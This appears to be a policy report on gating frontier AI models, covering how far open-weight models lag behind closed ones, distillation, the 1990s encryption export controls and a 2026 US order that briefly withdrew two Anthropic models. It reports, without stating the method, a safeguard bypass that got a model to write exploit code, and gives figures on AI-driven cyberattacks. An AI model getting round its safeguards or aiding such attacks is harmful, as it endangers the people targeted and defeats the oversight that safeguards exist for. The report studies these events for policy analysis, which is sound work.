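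These open models were matching closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them. Open models may not have done so by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from that month that the best open model for cyber work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind. That puts it level with closed models from between mid-March and mid-April, close to the time of the jumps. A sudden advance by the leading closed models can lengthen the lag even while open models keep improving.

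K3's results also help estimate *e*, the harm a substitute allows as a fraction of the harm the original allows. On the simulated network, K3 got about 60% as far as the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best publicly released models, so *e* is closer to 15% if only a finished attack counts. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeats are also cheap: AISI estimated that a full run of GLM-5.2 on this network cost about $46. They would be harder against real companies, which, unlike the simulation, have defenders whom a failed attempt can alert.

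A model can trail the leaders and still be good enough for a serious attack. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which trails the best closed model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

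In biology, one comparison from 2025 suggests that open models lag almost no distance behind closed ones. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge and troubleshooting for laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available, and published the weights in August 2025.

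On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scored slightly below o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. So gpt-oss was at least six months behind in general ability but nearly level on this biological test. The test might understate the leader's advantage, because the best models had nearly mastered it, all scoring within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But if an attacker needs only expert-level answers, withholding the best closed model in 2025 would have kept little of that knowledge out of reach.

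### Why followers catch up

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though it marks that figure as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train K2.5, about an eleventh as many. That is far below the 10^26 threshold in American proposals and also below the European Union's 10^25, so a licensing rule with either threshold would not have covered K2.5 even if Moonshot had been an American company.

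Followers also learn from what others publish. Anyone who read K3's technical report and downloaded its training tools could skip some of the experiments Moonshot had paid for. Even a leader that publishes no methods shows its rivals that a capability is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their money.

Distillation gives followers more direct help. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were training their models on the outputs of leading American ones in increasingly sophisticated ways.

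Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought Moonshot was closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and examples from a stronger model are especially useful at this stage.

Distillation may also explain K3's weak results at exploiting software flaws, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. A rival that trains on American models' answers may see few examples of that skill because the companies' safeguards block many requests for attacks. The British and American testers had those safeguards switched off for the American models, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that Moonshot could not easily have copied. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model slow the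 spread of a dangerous skill as well as stopping individual misuse.

Followers do not necessarily close the gap, however. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient training in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and every developer gets more from its existing computing power (the performance effect). The developers with the most computing power can use that gain to reach new capabilities first, so these keep appearing at a few large companies even as older ones spread. A gate on the newest models can still work if the government can regulate those companies.

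### How much delay a hold produces

A simple model shows how the lag limits a gate. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that an authority holds back a leading model for *d* months, and that followers would need *L* months to match it if it stayed unreleased. The public gets the capability when the hold ends or when a follower catches up, whichever comes first. The hold therefore delays public availability by

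min(*d*, *L*),

the smaller of the two numbers.

The measured lag probably understates *L*, because researchers measured it while followers could train on the leader's outputs. Suppose the measured lag is 6 months and the lag without those outputs would be 10. Then a 3-month hold buys 3 months, and a 12-month hold buys 10, which is less than the authority wanted but more than the measured 6.

The result is different for someone who needs a copy without safeguards. A hosted model comes with monitoring and refusals, so a serious attacker may prefer to wait for an open-weight equivalent. With no hold, the open-weight copy arrives at month 6. With a 3-month hold, followers get the leader's outputs from month 3, and if they then need their usual 6 months, the copy arrives at month 9. With a 12-month hold, followers build an equivalent without those outputs by month 10. If *M* is the measured lag,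 the hold delays the open-weight copy by min(*d*, *L* − *M*).

| Length of hold | Capability first public in any form | Open copy arrives | Delay to the open copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 6 | None |
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| 12 months | Month 10 | Month 10 | 4 months |

On these assumptions, the more followers depend on the leader, the longer a hold delays open copies. If distillation and imitation contributed nothing, *L* would equal *M*, and holding back an American hosted model would not delay the open copy at all. The critics of licensing are right about that case.

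Nobody has measured *L* directly, because leading companies rarely keep a model entirely to themselves for long. Some indirect evidence suggests that it is longer than *M*. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's next flagship model partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new blocks on distillation, but also to American limits on computing power, so the effect of the blocks alone is unclear. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would lengthen both *L* and *M*.

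Short holds depend less on these unknowns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days between producing a much stronger model and using it to build the next one. A hold of that length is shorter than most of the measured lags, so the authority would get nearly all the delay it asked for, at least until the capability first became public. The gain would be smaller if the developer had already planned to spend some of those weeks on testing.

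### Using the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she expects capabilities to spread, and she wants governments to use the buffer to prepare.

AISI treats the cyber lag in the same way and calls it "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Defenders have this time even without a licensing regime, because open models already trail closed ones. A hold can lengthen it if the authority lets defenders use the model during the hold. In the illustration, with no hold, defenders get the model at month 0 and have six months before an open copy appears. With a 3-month hold, they have nine months if they still get the model at month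 0, but only six if they have to wait until month 3.

How much the extra months help depends on how long defenders need to prepare. The attacks on Firefox worked because users had not yet received fixes that were already public. The browser's makers might be able to shorten that wait within a few months by changing how they publish and ship updates. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers would still be exposed, but it might use the time to disconnect the most vulnerable ones from the internet.

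Some defenders also benefit when open-weight models catch up. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, where Moonshot published K3, used open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems. A security team without access to the best closed models may have to wait for a comparable open one to do the same.

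## What happened when the United States gated software that others could supply

A comparable product outside a gate weakens the gate only if people switch to it. Displacement means that users or developers switch to an ungated supplier because of the gate. It is hard to measure because people also switch to save money or get something better, and some who leave after a rule takes effect would have left anyway. Two American episodes provide evidence, the export controls on encryption in the 1990s and the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

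US export law includes a test for whether buyers can get a controlled product from abroad. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could find that a product had "foreign availability". Its regulations required that the product actually be available from outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. In 1989 the department used the test to lift controls on a common class of desktop computer, over the Pentagon's objections, because foreign manufacturers were selling similar machines.

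Congress replaced most of that act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The newer law includes a statement of policy that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective on goods that are widely available abroad, but it does not forbid such controls. A finding of foreign availability shows only that buyers could switch to foreign suppliers, not how many will.

### Encryption as a munition

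Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, which is too many to try.

At the start of the 1990s the State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies generally needed a licence to export products for keeping messages secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications. From 1992 software companies could get quick approval for mass-market products if they limited the keys to 40 bits.

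Strong encryption software spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. From 1992 PGP used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, so part of what the law forbade Americans to export had come from Europe.

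Later versions of PGP left the country legally because the controls applied to source code (the text that programmers write) on a disk, but not to the same code printed in a book. PGP's makers printed the code, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. The job took about 70 people more than 1,000 hours.

Foreign companies were also making their own products. In a survey published in June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good on average as American ones.

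That looks like a strong case for foreign availability, but President Clinton had already freed the government from having to act on it. In November 1996 he moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, whose rules included a foreign availability test. The same executive order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. Commerce could still consider foreign availability, but it did not have to act on what it found.

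### Bernstein and the retreat from licensing

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech.

In May 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected largely to the procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for the whole process, and denied applicants review by a court. A licensing system with clear standards, deadlines and appeals might have fared better.

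The ruling never became settled law. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules. A judge dismissed what remained of the suit in 2003. Another federal judge, in Washington, had already rejected a similar challenge from the engineer Philip Karn, who had permission to export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the book's code. There is a separate dispute over whether the reasoning about source code extends to model weights.

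The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996 it let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let officials obtain users' keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to banks, insurers and some other businesses. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

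Foreign competition was one of several reasons for this retreat. The software industry lobbied hard, online shops needed secure payments, the government was losing in the California courts, and more than 250 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The George Washington survey counted products rather than customers, so it did not measure how far foreign products had displaced American ones. American companies still made the browsers and operating systems that most of the world used.

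### What the encryption controls slowed

Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and the computer scientist Susan Landau have argued that the controls achieved more than this history suggests. They say the government's practical aim was to slow the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, and that it succeeded for much of the decade.

Export controls forced companies that sold software worldwide to maintain two versions or ship a single weak one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. The weaker version was easier to obtain, so many Americans used it too. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption after eight days of work on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

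Official studies from the time support this reading. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported the same year that the controls had contained American encryption hardware reasonably well, but that software was harder to contain.

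Users abroad had remedies, such as Fortify, a free program distributed by the Australian programmer Farrell McKay that upgraded Netscape's export browser to 128-bit encryption. But foreign availability does little for people who never look for an alternative, and to use Fortify, they had to know their browser was weak, care about it, and find the fix.

The weak settings also outlasted the law. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that makes a browser and a website use the short keys once meant for export. More than a third of the web servers with trusted certificates still accepted those keys, 15 years after the government stopped requiring them. This is good evidence that the controls shaped what engineers built. It is also evidence that they did harm, since the people exposed to the attack were ordinary users of banks and shops.

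It is harder to say how long the controls delayed the spread of encryption. Firefox users did not load half of their web pages over encrypted connections until January 2017, long after the controls had ended. Website owners had other reasons to wait, including the price of certificates and the extra load on their servers. The controls probably held back strong encryption in mass-market products for several years, but they did little to stop anyone who went looking for it.

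This evidence is mixed for AI licensing. The most worrying attacker resembles the person who sought out PGP more than the one who used whatever Netscape supplied. But some people who misuse AI are impulsive or unskilled, and a gate may stop them even when a determined person can get around it.

### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

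The order also states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. But that disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the voluntary scheme, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export controls.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to give access to any "foreign person", "wherever located". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic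 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering all foreigners was new. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the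 law did not require them to.

The rule led to a worldwide shutdown because it applied to nationality as well as location. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its business customers had a similar problem because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, a company's internal tools might automatically send requests to the model on behalf of foreign staff.

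Distributors of strong encryption faced a similar rule in the 1990s. MIT, which hosted PGP for download, asked visitors to declare that they were eligible to receive it. Such a declaration is easy to fake, but the software was already abroad. Anthropic, by contrast, held the only authorised supply of its models and risked prosecution if it guessed wrong about who was eligible.

Lawyers doubted that the government had the power it used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights. Commerce might reply that access amounts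 to release because a rival can distil the model from its answers. The essay finds this weak because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### Which capability was available elsewhere?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

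If those results are right, the behaviour in the report was available from a Chinese company as well as several American ones, and withholding Fable did nothing to limit access to it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the claim is specific and other people could check it. Within a week, members of Congress from both parties asked the right question. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the worrying capability was unique to one model or also present in unrestricted ones, "including open weight models".

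The answer changes if the controlled item is the whole model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Someone who removed all of Fable's safeguards would have had those abilities, and no foreign supplier offered an equal. Testers had not found a way to do this, but Anthropic concedes that no model is likely to be fully resistant. A foreign-availability test for AI would therefore need to specify whether it compares models as people can use them or models with their safeguards removed. The June order looks pointless if the test compares models as people can use them. If it compares them without safeguards, the order guarded against something that had not happened.

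### What changed before the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let named "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, referred to commitments by Anthropic on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

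Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests then go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about misuse, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research.

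The order produced changes that outlasted it, but how much they improved safety is less clear. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that officials did not specify which changes had persuaded them. If attackers could already do what the blocked technique allowed, the new classifier mainly affected people debugging their own software. The promise of earlier testing may matter more, because it applies to future models whose abilities nobody else can yet match.

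### GPT-5.6 and "de facto licensing"

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partner organisations, all approved by the government. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, but called the preview the best route to a wider release within weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

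The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In August it finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but reportedly did not publish it. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration could use the same secret power to reward the president's friends and punish his opponents.

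The description is almost literally true of Anthropic, because for 18 days Commerce read the law as requiring a licence. OpenAI received only a request, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. A company that had just seen a rival lose its best product would probably not treat the request as optional.

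The arrangement set no deadlines and offered no appeal, much like the encryption rules that the appeals judges faulted in 1999. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out the process.

### Did the shutdown send users to Chinese models?

Many commentators thought the order helped Chinese developers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began releasing GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights a few days later. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) calls this "the market's reply". R Street's *Model Panic* holds that the shutdown gave Chinese developers a boost. In an August letter, five Democratic senators warned that customers who could not predict Washington's next move might hedge by adopting Chinese models (reproduced in Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues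 Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order could have influenced the model's marketing and perhaps its timing, but not Z.ai's decision to build it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite a figure that Chinese models account for roughly 61% of use among leading models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Gülen (2026) reported that figure in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* in February, almost four months before the shutdown.

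The senators pointed to a Chinese laboratory's share price, which they said had roughly doubled. On Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% and closed up 32.8%, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). Investors had just learned of both the order and a new Zhipu model, and Quartz (2026) reported that banks were raising their bets on Chinese AI developers. The shares had also been climbing for months. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) puts the rise since January at around 2,000% and attributes it partly to Beijing's support for the industry. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and with so much other news, Zhipu's price doesn't show how much the order changed those expectations.

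Usage data is more direct. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), collected OpenRouter's traffic for June and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share. Traffic is counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The table uses the post's figures, and the last column adds together its five Chinese vendors (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent).

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Five Chinese vendors |
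|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June, release and shutdown | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but the Chinese vendors' combined share fell too. Between the second week and the last, Z.ai gained 6.7 points while the other four Chinese vendors lost a combined 8.5. The simplest reading is that many users moved from one Chinese model to another and OpenAI picked up some traffic. Total traffic was also growing, and Anthropic's rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's release to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable was still unavailable.

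The daily figures point the same way. On the weekend after the order, use of Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, fell from its usual 63 billion tokens a day to about 40 billion. On Monday it was still only 50 billion. It jumped on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 to developers. If the loss of Fable had been driving people to Z.ai, some increase should have appeared before there was a new model to try. (The daily count also shows that the zeros in the table are wrong. Z.ai had nearly 2% of traffic in the first week, which makes its later gain somewhat smaller.)

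A second set of figures comes from Vercel, whose gateway connects business applications to AI models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June, up from 11% in April. The rise began before anything had been shut down, so the shutdown cannot account for all of it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone went from under 1% of tokens to 17% in May.

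Price explains much of the longer trend. Quartz (2026) reported in July that American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models every week since early February, and that an OpenRouter analyst said these models cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones. Companies use cheap models for bulk work, so these models' share of tokens exaggerates their commercial importance. Open-weight models accounted for less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, while Anthropic accounted for 61%.

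Anthropic's business does not seem to have suffered lasting damage by July. Its share of spending on the gateway rose to 65% that month, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026). Willison's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* cites Financial Times figures that put its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Some customers could still have left, or decided not to join, without it being visible in these totals.

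### What 18 days can show

The shutdown was a mild test of whether restrictions push customers to other suppliers. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. A rule that withheld a whole generation of models from every American company would leave customers with much less choice.

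The shutdown was still useful to researchers because it removed a model for reasons unrelated to what users wanted. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracks the output of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as they lost Fable and then got it back. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. If users got about as much done without the highest-scoring model, as the title indicates, many had little reason to leave, although their other work may have depended on it more. The study covers people who were using Anthropic's tool, so it leaves out those who went elsewhere.

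Companies also take longer than 18 days to change suppliers, because they have to test a new model, check its security and negotiate a contract. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites billing data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Some of that rise may be a response to what happened in June, but it is impossible to tell how much from two figures six months apart.

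Governments move even more slowly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the cut-off will strengthen demand for national models and open weights. That is plausible, and June traffic figures could not refute it. The available data rules out a rush from Anthropic to Chinese models on OpenRouter that month, but not a slow loss of trust.

None of these figures describes attackers either. OpenRouter and Vercel mostly serve programmers and businesses, who choose based on price, quality and convenience. An attacker has different reasons to switch and is less likely to appear in a vendor's monthly report.

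### Why the encryption precedent fits AI only in part

PGP itself crossed the border, so foreigners had the same program as Americans and could copy it at almost no cost. Fable's weights, by contrast, stayed on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Z.ai didn't need to steal them to offer an alternative, because it had trained a different model separately.

That affects how far each government could reverse a release. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP even under threat of prison, while Anthropic switched off Fable within hours and later restored it with a new safeguard. Washington had no similar control over GLM-5.2, and neither did Beijing once people abroad had the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that China's rules on AI services apply to deployment within China and give Beijing no power to recall copies held overseas.

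The two cases also differ greatly in how long rivals need to catch up. Foreign programmers could build strong encryption from published ciphers, and by 1999 their products matched American ones. Matching a leading AI model takes months and a great deal of computing power. No openly available model matched Fable during the 18 days of the order, so Commerce did keep the public from having a model that good during that time.

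The encryption controls weakened the software that most people used, even though the lag before a capability became public was close to zero for much of the decade. Measuring only that lag would miss this effect. An AI gate could have a similar effect if it changes the models built into phones, browsers and office software, even while better ones can be downloaded. Whether that reduces harm depends on whether the people a government is worried about use the built-in models.

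Withdrawing a model cuts off existing customers, which the encryption controls did not do. A business that had bought a licensed copy of an encryption program could keep using it whatever Washington did next. Fable's customers lost access overnight, and each now has a reason to keep a second supplier. An analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some work to GLM while keeping their American models. Splitting work this way barely changes the traffic figures, but a company that does it has already tested an alternative and can move the rest of its work much faster if the government shuts down another model.

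## What national law can do about foreign developers and published weights

Premise 2 of the leakage argument is that the state cannot reach model sources outside its licensing regime. This is only partly true for open-weight models, because several companies may handle a model between developer and user, and some of them may be American.

For example, the American home-rental company Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they include an assistant handling roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The models run on a service provider's servers in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The US government therefore has no payment to block,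 but it could act against the site that distributes the weights, the company that runs the servers, Alibaba or Airbnb.

### The developer

A country can write a law that covers foreigners, but it can enforce the law only where it can seize property, block payments or arrest someone. American bills tend to claim a wide scope. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, and the definition does not mention a developer's nationality. To "deploy" a model is to make it available in that commerce "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", whether or not anyone pays. A Chinese company that offered Americans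 a model above that threshold as a free download would probably be covered.

Such a company would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Alibaba might take that fine seriously, since its shares trade in New York. A smaller laboratory with no American office, investors or bank account could ignore it, although Washington could still stop Americans from paying for the laboratory's hosted service.

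The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see its unredacted records at any time. But the July text counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese laboratory's payments to Chinese engineers and power companies are arguably neither, so the laboratory might stay out of both higher tiers however much it spends.

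Other foreign models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, fall below the compute threshold. The July text lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, which is the opposite of what the 2023 white paper proposed.

The US Treasury Secretary has raised sanctions as another option. Sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, which would hurt a laboratory that sells hosted access or wants American investors. They would have less effect on the spread of weights that the laboratory gives away. The president also cannot use the 1977 law behind most American sanctions to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. Whether the exception covers model weights is unsettled.

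### What the three bills add

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. A third bill, FRONTIER, sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations to do the checking. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

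All of this testing needs the developer's cooperation, and American evaluators cannot work inside a Beijing laboratory without permission. If a Chinese developer never applies for approval, the regulator can treat its release as unlawful, but then has to find someone within reach to punish. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim could win a lawsuit against a Chinese developer but be unable to collect because the developer has no assets in the United States.

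Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models continue to lag commercial ones by the same amount as in 2026, they will match today's best commercial models well before then. The government could, however, use emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

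The July version of FRONTIER would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days at a time on a full one. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Such an order could take a hosted model offline, but for an open-weight model it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The orders apply to developers, so they would not stop Airbnb from using a copy it already had. The sponsors' summary lists no federal duties for companies that only host or use someone else's model, and leaves the states free to regulate use.

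Older bills dealt with open weights more directly. Under the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), open-source release expressly counted as deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have banned deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. FRONTIER's July text instead lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can amount to a "substantial modification". An American company that had sold a hosted model for a year and then published its weights would have to produce a new transparency report, but would not need permission.

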